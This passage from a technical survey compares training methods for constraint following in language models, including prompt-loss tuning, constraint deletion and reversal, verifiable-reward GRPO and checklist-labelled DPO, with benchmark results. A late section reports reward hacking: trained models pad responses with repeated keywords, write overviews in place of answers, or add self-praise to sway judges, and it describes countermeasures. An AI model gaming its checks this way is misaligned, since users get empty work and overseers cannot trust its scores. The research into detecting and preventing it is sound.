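They trained Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, and tested it on classification tasks with reworded or corrupted instructions. Average accuracy was 2.5 points higher than after ordinary training on the same data. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) examines whether ordinary fine-tuning, with only one phrasing of the instruction in each training run, can itself make a model less sensitive to wording.

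The method only partly addresses constraints. It pulls paraphrases together, but its contrasting examples change the input and keep the instruction the same. As a result, nothing in the loss pushes "at most 50 words" away from "at least 50 words", which differ by only one word. Contrasting examples that changed a constraint would push such phrases apart.

### Training on the prompt's own words

Supervised fine-tuning normally trains a model to predict the response from the prompt, but not to predict the prompt itself. In *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict both, leaving out only the fixed markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. This method raises the probability of the training prompts as well as the responses, without comparing either to alternatives.

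They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on seven small datasets and used GPT-4 to compare its answers with those of an older OpenAI model on AlpacaEval. On a dataset of about 13,500 examples with long prompts and short answers, the win rate rose from 4.4% to 9.8%. On another of about 9,200 examples, it rose from 21.5% to 30.8%. On LIMA, which has about 1,000 carefully chosen examples with longer answers, it stayed at 33%. In further tests, the gains were larger with fewer training examples.

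Shi and colleagues attribute the gains to less overfitting. After training on LIMA, the new model predicted its training responses slightly worse than the ordinary model did (a loss of 1.45 against 1.37) but predicted responses in a different dataset better (1.17 against 1.32). This explanation does not involve reading prompts more carefully, and none of their benchmarks specifically measures whether a model obeys constraints.

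Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, did include IFEval. They gave prompt tokens and response tokens separate weights between 0 and 1 and tried 35 combinations on each of five models and three datasets. The usual choice, 0 for prompts and 1 for responses, did not have the best average score in any of the 15 settings. This is weak evidence against it, because if all 35 combinations were equally good, an arbitrary one would still have about a 65% chance of never coming first.

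The best prompt weight was higher for IFEval than for any other benchmark, averaging 0.48, compared with 0.17 for a set of hard reasoning tasks. The best response weight was lowest for IFEval, at 0.43. In many cases, training on prompts alone raised the IFEval score above that of the untrained model.

Chatterjee and colleagues suggest a reason. They found that ordinary fine-tuning lowered the probability the model gave the training prompts, even though the loss didn't include them, while the probability of the responses hardly changed in most models. They suspect that this drop in prompt probability makes the model worse at understanding instructions, but they didn't test that link directly, and a model could give a prompt a low probability and still follow it.

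Some of the benefit lasted through preference training. Chatterjee and colleagues ran DPO on every fine-tuned model, using about 60,000 ordinary preference pairs. The best combination of weights beat the ordinary one by a relative 8% on average, but picking the best of 35 results after seeing the scores exaggerates the gain. The weights that had worked best before DPO had an advantage of 2.4%. Both figures are averages over five benchmarks, most of which have little to do with constraints.

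## Changing the prompts in the data and keeping the ordinary loss

mDPO and IOPO build the comparison of prompts into the loss. A developer can instead change the prompts in the training data and then run ordinary DPO, so the $\log Z$ terms cancel and training needs no extra memory.

On this view, models fail to follow constraints because ordinary preference data gives them little to learn from. The Meta and New York University researchers fixed the data for length limits, and later methods do something similar for many kinds of constraint.

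### Deleting constraints

In the Persona IF preference pairs for Tülu 3, the rejected response answers a version of the prompt with one constraint relaxed. Other methods delete constraints, so the rejected response for "Describe Lisbon in at most 50 words" is an answer to "Describe Lisbon". Training does not use the shortened prompt itself.

*MuSC* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this without a stronger model. The model being trained splits a prompt into separate constraints and deletes a random 30% of them, but never the first, which usually sets the task. It then writes the prompt with and without the deleted constraints and answers both versions. Because one model writes both responses, they should have a similar style, unlike those in He and colleagues' pairs.

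The method doesn't check whether the winning response meets the constraints. In the paper's main example, the prompt asks for a four-line poem about the night with five words per line and no mention of the moon or stars. The shortened prompt leaves out the number of lines and the ban, and the resulting poem has three lines and mentions stars. But the winning poem begins "Moonlight glows on still lakes", so it breaks the ban as well. The pair can still help the model learn to count lines, but not to follow the ban.

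The full MuSC method also changes the loss, weighting each token according to how the model's confidence in it differs between the two prompts. Huang and colleagues also report results without the weights, using ordinary DPO plus a small supervised term. Before training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct fully satisfied 24% of the prompts in CFBench, with GPT-4o as judge. Training on pairs from 2,000 existing prompts raised this to 30%, with or without the weights. When the model also wrote the training prompts, the score was 28% without the weights and 32% with them. So the ordinary loss produced at least half of the improvement in both cases.

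But small differences in these scores aren't very reliable, since the paper gives both 30% and 34% for what appears to be the same trained model.

A comparison with Self-Reward gives some support for changing the prompt. In Self-Reward, a model samples several responses to the full prompt and rates them itself. On the same 2,000 prompts, it reached 27% with the model's own ratings and 26% with GPT-4's, so better judging didn't help. Huang and colleagues suggest that responses from one model to one prompt are often too similar to make a useful pair.

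They also tried generating the loser from a prompt with an opposite or unrelated constraint. Both alternatives gave 28%, compared with 34% for deletion in the same test. They think the resulting losers were too different from the winners. This test gives little evidence about the value of opposite constraints in training prompts, because MuSC used the altered prompts only to generate losers.

In *MM-IFEngine*, Ding, Wu and colleagues applied deletion to prompts that include an image. The winners came from InternVL2.5-78B, a large vision-language model, and had to meet about 80% of the constraints. The losers came from the much smaller Qwen2-VL-7B, which was given the prompt with a third, two thirds or all of its constraints deleted. In another version, it was given every constraint but not the image. The table shows the effect of DPO on the IFEval score, which is the average of the share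 of prompts satisfied in full and the share of individual constraints met.

| What the small model saw when writing losers | Qwen2-VL-7B | LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 47.4 | 50.7 |
| Image and two thirds of the constraints | 57.9 | 64.3 |
| Image and one third of the constraints | 58.4 | 69.7 |
| Image and no constraints | 59.7 | 69.1 |
| All the constraints but no image | 54.7 | 64.8 |

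The last row is evidence against deleted constraints explaining the gains. Its rejected responses came from prompts with every constraint in place, yet training on them produced 59% of the best improvement for Qwen2-VL and 74% for LLaVA-NeXT. Much of the benefit may come from pairing a large model's responses with a small model's, since the large model is probably better at following constraints. A version in which the small model saw the whole prompt would have measured this directly, but Ding and colleagues don't report one.

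Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a closer comparison in *CARL*. They trained Qwen3-8B on BlocksWorld, puzzles about moving blocks into a required arrangement. For ordinary DPO, they paired correct and incorrect plans the model had written for the full prompt. For the other version, they kept correct plans as winners but drew losers at random from the model's responses to prompts without the constraints. With the same number of pairs, ordinary DPO solved 51.4% of the puzzles and the version with deleted constraints solved 53.8%, a difference of 12 puzzles out of 500. The untrained model solved 31.2%, so most of the gain didn't depend on deleting the constraints.

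BlocksWorld is also a weak test of whether a model reads constraints, because the rules are the same in every puzzle. A model could learn them once and ignore that part of the prompt. Constraints do vary between prompts in the TravelPlanner benchmark, but Qi and colleagues report no DPO results for it. Their main method there is reinforcement learning with an added reward for how much the constraints change the model's output probabilities. It raised the share of fully valid plans from 45.0% to 56.1%, but it changes the training objective as well as the prompts.

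Deletion alone never reverses a label, because the shortened prompt isn't in the training data. The model can therefore still learn the shortcut unless other prompts, such as those that set a minimum length, happen to favour the opposite kind of response.

### Rewriting constraints to fit a response

A response that fails to follow one prompt may correctly follow another. *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) borrows this idea from methods for training agents to reach goals. If an agent aims for one place and arrives at another, its path still shows correctly how to reach the second. The paper's method, hindsight instruction relabelling, has the model answer a question, rewrites the instruction to match the answer, and trains the model to produce that answer under the new instruction.

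Imitation alone could still leave the model giving the same output whatever the instruction. To discourage this, they added a loss that compares prompts. If $o_i$ is the output for instruction $p_i$ and question $q_i$, the loss is

$$-\log \frac{P(o_i \mid p_i, q_i)}{\sum_k P(o_i \mid p_k, q_k)}$$

where $k$ runs over all the examples in the batch. It falls when an output becomes likelier under its own prompt than under the others, so it contains an input preference. On 12 reasoning tasks, the method beat PPO by 11.2% on average and imitation of correct answers alone by 32.6%. These tasks tested whether answers were right, and the rewritten instructions depended only on that, so the results say little about constraints such as word limits.

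Constraint back-translation, a method from 2024, applies the idea to constraints. A model reads an existing response and writes constraints that the response already satisfies. Given the 40-word description of Lisbon, for example, the model might add "in fewer than 50 words" to the prompt.

In *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) start from a prompt that already has constraints and reverse the ones a response breaks. Their method, RPO, addresses a problem with choosing the preferred response by the number of constraints it meets. Suppose a prompt has six constraints, A to F. One response meets A, B, C and D, and the other meets D, E and F. The first wins four to three, but DPO then also pushes the model towards breaking E and F, because the winner breaks them and the loser doesn't.

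Reversing E and F in the prompt removes this conflict. If E was "at most 200 words", it becomes "more than 200 words". The first response now meets all six constraints, and the second meets only D. Reversing A, B and C instead makes the second response perfect:

| Constraints in the prompt | First response meets | Second response meets |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E, F | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| A, B, C, D, not E, not F | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
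| not A, not B, not C, D, E, F | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

RPO trains on both altered prompts, and each response is preferred under one of them, so these are crossed pairs. Even two responses that meet the same number of constraints can form such pairs, as long as they don't meet the same ones.

Reversal also makes data easier to collect. Huang and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt from Llama-3.1-8B. For prompts with at least five constraints, this produced a pair with a perfect winner only 23% of the time. Having GPT-4o-mini revise the best response raised this only to 28%. With reversal, any response can become a perfect winner if the prompt is rewritten accurately.

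The full method also adds a term to the DPO loss:

$$-\log \sigma(h_w - h_l - \gamma g)$$

$g$ is the number of constraints that one response meets and the other breaks. In the example above, $g = 5$, so with the default $\gamma = 0.05$ the winner's lead must be 0.25 larger to reach the same loss. Setting $\gamma$ to zero gives ordinary DPO on the altered prompts. The table includes this version. The scores are the percentage of instructions fully satisfied on SysBench, which tests constraints in a system prompt over five turns, and average accuracy on Multi-IF.

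| Model and test | No further training | DPO, original prompts | DPO, reversed constraints | Full RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SysBench | 55.9 | 66.7 | 69.8 | 71.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Multi-IF | 66.6 | 66.7 | 68.1 | 69.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SysBench | 56.6 | 63.1 | 65.6 | 67.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Multi-IF | 63.2 | 63.1 | 65.5 | 66.3 |

The altered data accounts for between 58% and 74% of RPO's lead over DPO, and the extra term accounts for the rest. On Multi-IF, DPO on the original prompts barely changed the scores, while the same loss on altered prompts raised them by about two points.

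RPO's larger dataset doesn't explain its advantage over DPO. Full RPO used about 20,000 pairs and DPO about 5,000, but when both used 5,000, RPO scored 70.9 on SysBench and DPO 66.7. Giving DPO 20,000 pairs barely changed its score. RPO also helped larger models, though its lead over DPO on SysBench was 6.6 points for Llama-3.1-70B and only 1.8 for Qwen2.5-72B.

The resulting pairs contain some noise, although Huang and colleagues call them noise-free. When they checked 500 reversed constraints by hand, 85.2% were correct and another 4.0% were acceptable. In 8.4% the reversal was wrong, and 2.4% of the constraints had no opposite. One mistake turned "end with an exclamation mark" into "end with a period". A response ending in a question mark breaks both, so it wouldn't fully satisfy the new prompt. If 89.2% of reversals are acceptable and errors are independent, only about 71% of prompts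 with three reversals would have all three acceptable.

The instructions for reversing constraints also contain an error. They give "at most three" as the opposite of "at least three", but a response with exactly three meets both. GPT-4o-mini judged which constraints each response met, and any mistake would change the wrong constraint.

### Varying how valid responses overlap

Reversing a constraint produces a large change in the prompt. A model could learn to distinguish "at most 50 words" from "more than 50 words" without learning to apply the exact limit. Li and colleagues therefore include smaller changes in Cross-Relational Preference Learning (CRPL), which classifies each change by how the sets of valid responses overlap. If the original prompt asks for at most 50 words, the possible changes include:

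| Relationship | Changed constraint | Responses that meet both |
|---|---|---|
| Containment, tighter | At most 30 words | All that meet the new constraint |
| Containment, looser | At most 80 words | All that meet the original |
| Partial overlap | Between 30 and 80 words | Those with 30 to 50 words |
| Disjoint | At least 150 words | None |

DeepSeek v3.1, which is much larger than the models being trained, splits each prompt into constraints that code can check. It then changes one constraint at a time and tries to produce every relationship. Some combinations are impossible. For example, "Write in English" has no natural variant that only partly overlaps with it, so DeepSeek skips that case.

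The next step is to sample responses that satisfy only the original prompt, only the changed one, or both. In the partial-overlap example, these could have 20, 60 and 40 words respectively. The 20-word response beats the 60-word one under the original prompt but loses to it under the changed prompt, so these two responses form crossed pairs. The 40-word response beats the 60-word one under the original prompt and the 20-word one under the changed prompt, so a general preference for it would fit both of its pairs.

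Tightening or loosening a limit can't reverse a preference in this way, but it can show where the limit lies. For example, a 40-word response is acceptable under a 50-word limit but should lose to a 25-word response under a 30-word limit.

All of this depends on knowing which constraints a response meets. DeepSeek writes a separate program to check each constraint, and Li and colleagues keep the program only if it runs and gets at least five of six test cases right. A response counts as valid only if it passes every program.

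They compared these programs with the official IFEval checks on responses to 108 prompts. The separate programs never accepted a bad response, but they rejected 15 of the 81 good ones. A single program for the whole prompt rejected 34 good responses. A language model acting as judge rejected 29 good responses and accepted four bad ones. Rejecting a good response can do harm, because it could become the losing response in a preference pair.

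The main experiments used ordinary DPO on 12,000 pairs. Li and colleagues trained one version on pairs built from 433 IFEval prompts, keeping the other 108 for testing, and another on pairs from the training prompts of IFBench, the newer benchmark. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each model satisfied in full, and includes results from AutoIF's sampled and checked pairs for comparison.

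| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | Qwen2.5-7B, IFBench | Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | Llama-3.1-8B, IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 26.5 | 80.6 | 22.5 |
| AutoIF | 74.1 | 31.3 | 84.3 | 35.7 |
| CRPL on IFEval prompts | 90.7 | 32.0 | 88.0 | 36.4 |
| CRPL on IFBench prompts | 82.2 | 34.9 | 88.7 | 34.4 |

The rise from 71.2 to 90.7 is the largest gain, but it probably overstates how much the model improved at following constraints in general. The training and test prompts both came from IFEval, which has only 25 types of constraint. On IFBench, the same model beat AutoIF by 0.7 points, or about two prompts out of 294. The rise from 71.2 to 82.2 after training on IFBench prompts is a fairer result, and the final score is still eight points above AutoIF's. Both versions also improved on FollowBench, where Qwen's score rose from 50.9 to 55.4 or 57.5 depending on the version, so the benefit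 wasn't limited to constraints that code can check.

Li and colleagues also altered the test prompts in the same four ways. Before training, Qwen averaged 53.4% accuracy across the four kinds of change, compared with 71.2% on the original prompts. Its average was 52.5% after training with AutoIF and 66.9% after training with CRPL. This suggests that AutoIF's gain on the original prompts depended on their particular constraints. But the CRPL model had an advantage in this test because it had trained on prompts altered by the same procedure.

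In this comparison, AutoIF and the corrected-response method of He and colleagues each score 84.1 on the original prompts, which is probably a misprint. Both score 74.1 in the main results, and each method's share of individual constraints met is the same in both places.

Removing any one relationship from the training data lowered the IFEval score:

| Training data | IFEval |
|---|---|
| All relationships | 90.7 |
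| Without tighter or looser constraints (one kind removed at a time) | 85.9 and 84.7 |
| Without partial overlap | 84.3 |
| Without disjoint constraints | 82.9 |

Removing disjoint constraints caused the largest drop, as one would expect if reversed labels make the model use the prompt. The evidence for this ranking is thin, though, because the largest and smallest drops differ by only about three prompts out of 108. Removing disjoint constraints also leaves some reversed labels in the data, since some partial-overlap pairs have them too.

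The source of the responses may explain part of CRPL's success. In the main experiments, DeepSeek v3.1 wrote both the preferred and the rejected responses. When Li and colleagues switched to online DPO, which used responses from the model being trained, Qwen scored only 76.9 on IFEval after training on IFEval prompts. Llama's score fell much less, from 88.0 to 85.8.

Access to DeepSeek's responses isn't enough by itself, since plain sampling and checking also used them as winners and raised Qwen's IFEval score only to 75.7. But that method took its losers from Qwen, so the model could distinguish winners from losers by DeepSeek's style. CRPL's pairs largely avoid this shortcut because one model writes both responses. Comparing the two methods therefore doesn't isolate the effect of changing the prompts.

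The benefit was also smaller for Qwen3-8B, a newer model. It scored 89.4 on IFEval before training and 89.1 or 89.8 afterwards, depending on the training prompts. Its IFBench score rose from 25.6 to 29.6 or 28.5, so CRPL still helped on the harder test. The main results don't include IOPO or MuSC, which also change constraints in prompts, so it isn't clear how much classifying by overlap improves on simpler changes.

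## Scoring each constraint with programs and checklists

Li and colleagues tested each constraint with its own program, but used the results only to choose the better response in each pair. The model is still trained on a single label, "better", which doesn't show whether the other response broke the word limit, used a banned word or did both. Several groups think this label is the weak point of preference training, so they score each constraint separately and base the reward on those scores.

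### From a prompt to a reward

A script or a language model first lists the three constraints in the prompt "Describe Lisbon in at most 50 words, mention the trams and sound friendly". One program then counts the words in the response, another searches for "tram", and a judge model decides whether the tone is friendly. A 40-word response that mentions the trams in a flat tone passes the first two checks and fails the third. A formula combines the results into a reward, such as the share of constraints met, which here is 2/3.

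The last step is to update the model. When programs do the checking, researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and many of them now use the name for judge models as well. A common algorithm for the update is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, often 16, and GRPO compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

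$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}$$

Training makes responses with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. The model then writes new responses, so training continues to target its current mistakes.

The table puts the 40-word response (A) in a group of four:

| Response | At most 50 words | Trams | Friendly | Share met | $A_i$ | All or nothing | $A_i$ |
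|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 40 words, flat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |
| B: 180 words, friendly | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |
| C: 45 words, flat, no trams | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | −1.41 | 0 | −0.58 |
| D: 48 words, friendly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 1.73 |

An all-or-nothing reward is closer to what the user wants, but if the model hadn't written D, every reward would be zero and it would learn nothing from this prompt. Rewarding the share of constraints met would still separate A from C in that case, but a model can get most of that reward from easy constraints and never learn the hard one. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) notes that both ways of combining scores cause problems when used as rewards.

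A and B get the same reward although they broke different constraints. The total score therefore doesn't show which constraint failed, and this was the original complaint about preference labels. The model has to learn which one failed from many samples. *Rubrics to Tokens* tries to recover some of this information by turning scores for whole responses into rewards for individual tokens.

### How the prompt enters the score

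GRPO compares the scores of responses to the same prompt, so a bonus shared by all of them cancels, as it does in DPO. Because it never compares prompts, it doesn't learn from input preferences.

A learned reward model may neglect the prompt, but a word-count program's score depends on it because the prompt sets the word limit. If the training data contains both "at most 50 words" and "at least 150 words", the rewards for a short and a long response reverse between the two prompts, as they do in crossed pairs, without anyone having to construct the pairs.

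The model being trained can still find a shortcut if the constraints in its prompts are too similar. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI ran a related test in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*. For "at most N sentences", they drew N from 20 to 40 in training and from 1 to 20 in the test, and they split the ranges for other constraints in a similar way. A model that always wrote fewer than 20 sentences would satisfy all the training limits without paying attention to N. Models trained on separate ranges did consistently worse on IFEval than models trained on the test's own ranges. Training on ranges that included the test values and extended beyond them worked about as well as training on the test's own ranges, and often better. So even when the checker scores responses against the constraint in the prompt, the prompts have to vary enough that a model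 can't score well by ignoring it.

### Constraints that were not in training

Pyatkin and colleagues also built IFBench, which has 58 constraint types that aren't in IFEval. They include alternating between words with odd and even numbers of syllables and keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. The team added these constraints to 300 requests from real users, and people checked that each constraint suited its request.

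For training, the team wrote another 29 constraint types and combined them with the 25 from IFEval. Their main experiment started from Tülu 3 8B after its DPO stage. GRPO with program checks raised its IFEval score from 81.1 to 92.2 and its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6. Scores improved most for rules about individual words (from 7.0 to 48.1) and least for counting (from 45.3 to 53.1).

These figures make some of the test constraints look newer than they are. The training and test lists both include placing a given keyword at a given position in a given sentence. Other test constraints are harder versions of training ones, such as including at least ten palindromes instead of one. But many of the 58 types have no close match in training, and gains this large would be hard to get from the overlapping ones alone.

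More varied training helped with unseen constraints. Training on prompts with five or six constraints gave better results than training on prompts with up to three, although IFBench prompts have at most two. Adding more of IFEval's constraint types to the training mix raised the IFEval score but had less effect on the IFBench score.

The team also compared GRPO with DPO, using the same prompts and the same checking programs. For DPO, they collected responses from five other models and paired one that met every constraint with one that broke at least one. The table gives strict accuracy:

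| Starting model | Further training | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 after supervised fine-tuning | DPO | 76.9 | 25.2 |
| Tülu 3 after supervised fine-tuning | GRPO | 85.8 | 28.6 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | DPO | 79.7 | 29.3 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | GRPO | 89.7 | 30.6 |

GRPO led clearly on IFEval, by about nine and ten points, but the constraint types in IFEval were in the training data. On IFBench, whose constraints were unseen, it led by 3.4 and 1.3 points. That is about ten and four prompts out of 300, so some of that lead could be chance.

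GRPO and DPO also differed in more than their loss. GRPO trained on the model's own latest responses, while DPO trained on fixed responses from other models. The usable DPO pairs also came mostly from easy prompts. Of the responses that met every constraint, 54% were to prompts with one constraint and 2% were to prompts with five. With GRPO, a response to a hard prompt can earn partial credit even if no model meets every constraint.

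IFBench scores have risen much higher since 2025, when GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, a leaderboard from an independent testing company, ranked Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9%. Artificial Analysis (2026) had already dropped the benchmark from its overall index in June because it no longer separated the leading models well enough.

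The ranking doesn't follow general ability. In May, Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI, 2026) reported scores of 54.3% to 58.6% for three Claude models, one of which was near the top of Artificial Analysis's overall index. In the same piece, Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis says that instruction following rarely improves when models are trained for other things. Some developers train for it directly. Microsoft's *MAI-Thinking-1*, which describes a reasoning model, lists instruction-following environments among those used for reinforcement learning. But developers publish few details of this training, so we can't tell from the leaderboard how much of the rise in scores came from training with checkers.

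### Constraints that programs can't check

Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that many constraints people use can't be checked by a simple program, and that constraints chosen because they are checkable can seem contrived. *VerIF*, by Peng, Qi and colleagues at Tsinghua University, uses programs to check hard constraints (length, format and keywords) and a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, to check all the others, which it calls soft. Each check returns 1 if the response meets all the constraints of that type and 0 otherwise, and the reward is the average of the two. The 40-word Lisbon response would get 0.5.

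The training set has about 22,000 prompts with an average of 6.2 constraints, roughly 78% of them soft. The team had a language model derive most constraints from existing responses, as in constraint back-translation, so the combinations are usually realistic. Peng and colleagues expected reinforcement learning to help because their models could already produce correct responses sometimes. The share of IFEval prompts with at least one correct response was more than 20% higher with 64 attempts per prompt than with one.

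They trained Tülu 3 from its supervised stage, then repeated the training with parts of the reward removed:

| What the reward scored | IFEval | CFBench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 68.4 | 63 |
| Hard constraints by program, soft by judge | 84.5 | 72 |
| All constraints by judge | 81.7 | 70 |
| Soft constraints only, by judge | 76.2 | 73 |
| Hard constraints only, by program | 74.7 | 59 |

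Scoring only the hard constraints lowered the model's CFBench score below its starting point. CFBench covers many kinds of constraint, so the model probably improved on those the programs measured and got worse on the others. Scoring only the soft constraints, however, raised the IFEval score by nearly eight points, even though IFEval contains only hard ones. This supports using a judge despite its errors, at least when most constraints are soft.

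Those errors are frequent. Peng and colleagues gave their checkers pairs of responses in which one followed the prompt better, and the combination of programs and QwQ picked the right one in only 58.1% of pairs. Ties seem to count as failures, since programs alone scored 13.2% on pairs that differed in a soft constraint. Random errors mostly average out over many samples, but a consistent error is worse because the model can learn to exploit it. When the judge checked everything, the reward rose more during training than in the other versions, but the final model was slightly worse than the one trained with the full method. Peng and colleagues suggest that a judge may be easier to game than a program.

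A better judge helps a lot. Replacing QwQ with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which is larger but doesn't reason at length before answering, lowered the trained model's IFEval score from 84.5 to 76.9. But reasoning is slow, and computing rewards took about 80% of the training time with eight GPUs running the judge. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on 130,000 of QwQ's verdicts needed only one GPU, and the model trained with it scored 80.0 on IFEval.

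### Checklists that label preference pairs

The experiments discussed so far change both the training algorithm and the judge. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan et al., 2025) changes only how each preference pair is labeled, then runs ordinary DPO. Its results therefore give more direct evidence about whether output preferences can teach constraints.

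The 130,000 requests came unaltered from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. For each request, four small models wrote responses of varying quality. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then turned the ways a response might fail into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, each with a weight from 0 to 100.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model being trained, wrote two responses to each request. The larger model scored both responses from 0 to 100 on every question, and the team averaged 25 scores for each. Where a program could answer the question exactly, the team averaged in its result of 0 or 100. The response with the higher weighted total became the winner. The team kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one question, so in most of them the winner should be clearly better at something specific the user wanted.

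As a control, they had the same large model give each response a single overall score. They also tried Skywork, one of the best reward models on RewardBench. The FollowBench column gives the percentage of prompts on which the model met every constraint:

| Source of the labels | IFEval, strict | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 |
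| Skywork reward model | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 |
| Same judge, no checklist | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 |
| Checklist | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 |

InFoBench, like FollowBench, tests mostly open-ended constraints, and Arena-Hard tests general requests. Ordinary labels made the model worse on IFEval and FollowBench, while checklist labels improved or preserved every score. Both kinds of labels were tested with the same prompts, loss and large judge, which is good evidence that the judge's single verdict caused much of the problem. The programs don't explain the checklist labels' advantage either, since the FollowBench score was still 73.8 without them.

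The checklist raised the IFEval score by 2.3 points under loose scoring but only negligibly under strict scoring. The quality of the checklist also mattered, since training lowered the strict IFEval score to 69.5 when the large model wrote the checklist from the request without seeing any responses.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a Spanish translation of a greeting. When the judge gave a single verdict without a checklist, it scored both a correct translation and a string of fragments from several languages at 100. With the checklist, it gave the translation 95.2 and the fragments 0. The program also gave both responses 100, so only the judge's checklist score distinguished them.

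Checklist scores were better than Skywork's for teaching constraints but worse at predicting which response people prefer. On RewardBench's harder chat questions, they were right 80.7% of the time, compared with 89.9% for Skywork, and the gap was wider on safety.

Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that checklists encourage a model to attend to the whole request, while other labels may encourage selective attention. They point to FollowBench, where scores rose most for constraints on content, from 60.0 to 66.4, while Skywork's labels lowered them to 52.8. This is suggestive, but they didn't measure attention, and the gain is small. The scores move in steps of 0.8, which implies about 125 prompts, so the model improved on about eight of them. Oddly, the model also did better on format constraints when the team left the programs out, though programs should help most with those constraints.

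Scoring the responses took a lot of compute, about four days on eight high-end GPUs. Averaging five scores instead of 25 cut the time by more than half. Results were similar on IFEval and InFoBench but less consistent on FollowBench.

### Passing the checks and neglecting the task

A program that counts keywords will accept a text made up almost entirely of keywords. In an example from Pyatkin and colleagues, the prompt poses a problem about flower prices and asks for certain keywords, highlighted text and at least 972 words. Their trained model repeated the keywords in bold, over and over, and didn't solve the problem. The model's AlpacaEval 2 score also fell from 33.5 to 21.3, and GPT-4.1, given the prompts without their constraints, rated the trained model's responses lower than the original model's.

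Their remedy adds a general reward model. If $V$ is the reward from the programs and $S$ is the reward model's score, the final reward is

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7 \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7 \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

With one constraint worth one point, a good response that meets it scores 2 and a poor response that meets it scores 0.5. A response that breaks the constraint scores 0 regardless of quality, so a response that just repeats the keywords still scores higher than a useful answer that omits one.

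| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Programs only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Programs and reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The reward model restored most of the lost chat quality. The trained model kept less than a quarter of its gain on IFBench, though the paper describes the loss in constraint following as slight. It trained for 1,100 steps, compared with about 2,000 in a typical run, which may account for some of the difference.

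The damage isn't inevitable. After training with VerIF, Tülu 3's score rose from 7.9 to 22.0 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 78.8 to 83.4 on grade-school mathematics. That model started with a much lower chat score, which had less room to fall. But its reward also covered content and style, and a response that repeated keywords would have failed most of those checks.

Models can also exploit judges that score from a checklist. In early runs, Viswanathan and colleagues found that their model sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. They added a question to every checklist, with the maximum weight, asking whether the response directly addressed the request and suited its context. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes earlier work in which models added long evaluations of their own answers to convince the judge. The researchers responded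 by adding criteria against such tricks.

Longer checklists, usually called rubrics, are now common. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on about 900 tasks, each with 10 to 40 criteria written by experts, and used the share of criteria met as the reward. The researchers watched for responses that mentioned each criterion without adding substance, and for ones that exploited a judge's known biases, such as a preference for long answers.

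*Rubric Dropout* (2026) makes the reward harder to game by removing a random part of the rubric at every training step. It scores all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so comparisons between them stay fair, but a fixed template for pleasing the judge works less reliably. To detect gaming, the researchers track the gap between the training reward and a separate measure of quality that doesn't share its judge or rubric. They do this throughout the run because the two measures diverge late in training.

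## Whether the gains come from the loss or from the data

Zhang and colleagues credit IOPO's gains mainly to its loss, which compares prompts as well as responses. But IOPO also adds new data, which ordinary DPO can train on too. If most of the gains come from the data, a developer can keep the standard loss and focus on rewriting prompts.

### One sigmoid or two

Recall that IOPO's margin is the sum of two output margins and also the sum of two input margins:

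$$a + d - b - c = (a-b) + (d-c) = (a-c) + (d-b)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the implicit rewards of $y_1$ and $y_2$ under the first prompt, and $c$ and $d$ are their rewards under the second. What remains to choose is where to put the sigmoid:

| Loss on one set of crossed pairs | Formula | Pushes back against a prompt-free preference? |
|---|---|---|
| Output comparisons (ordinary DPO) | $-\log\sigma(a-b) - \log\sigma(d-c)$ | Yes |
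| Input comparisons | $-\log\sigma(a-c) - \log\sigma(d-b)$ | No |
| Joint (IOPO) | $-\log\sigma(a+d-b-c)$ | No |

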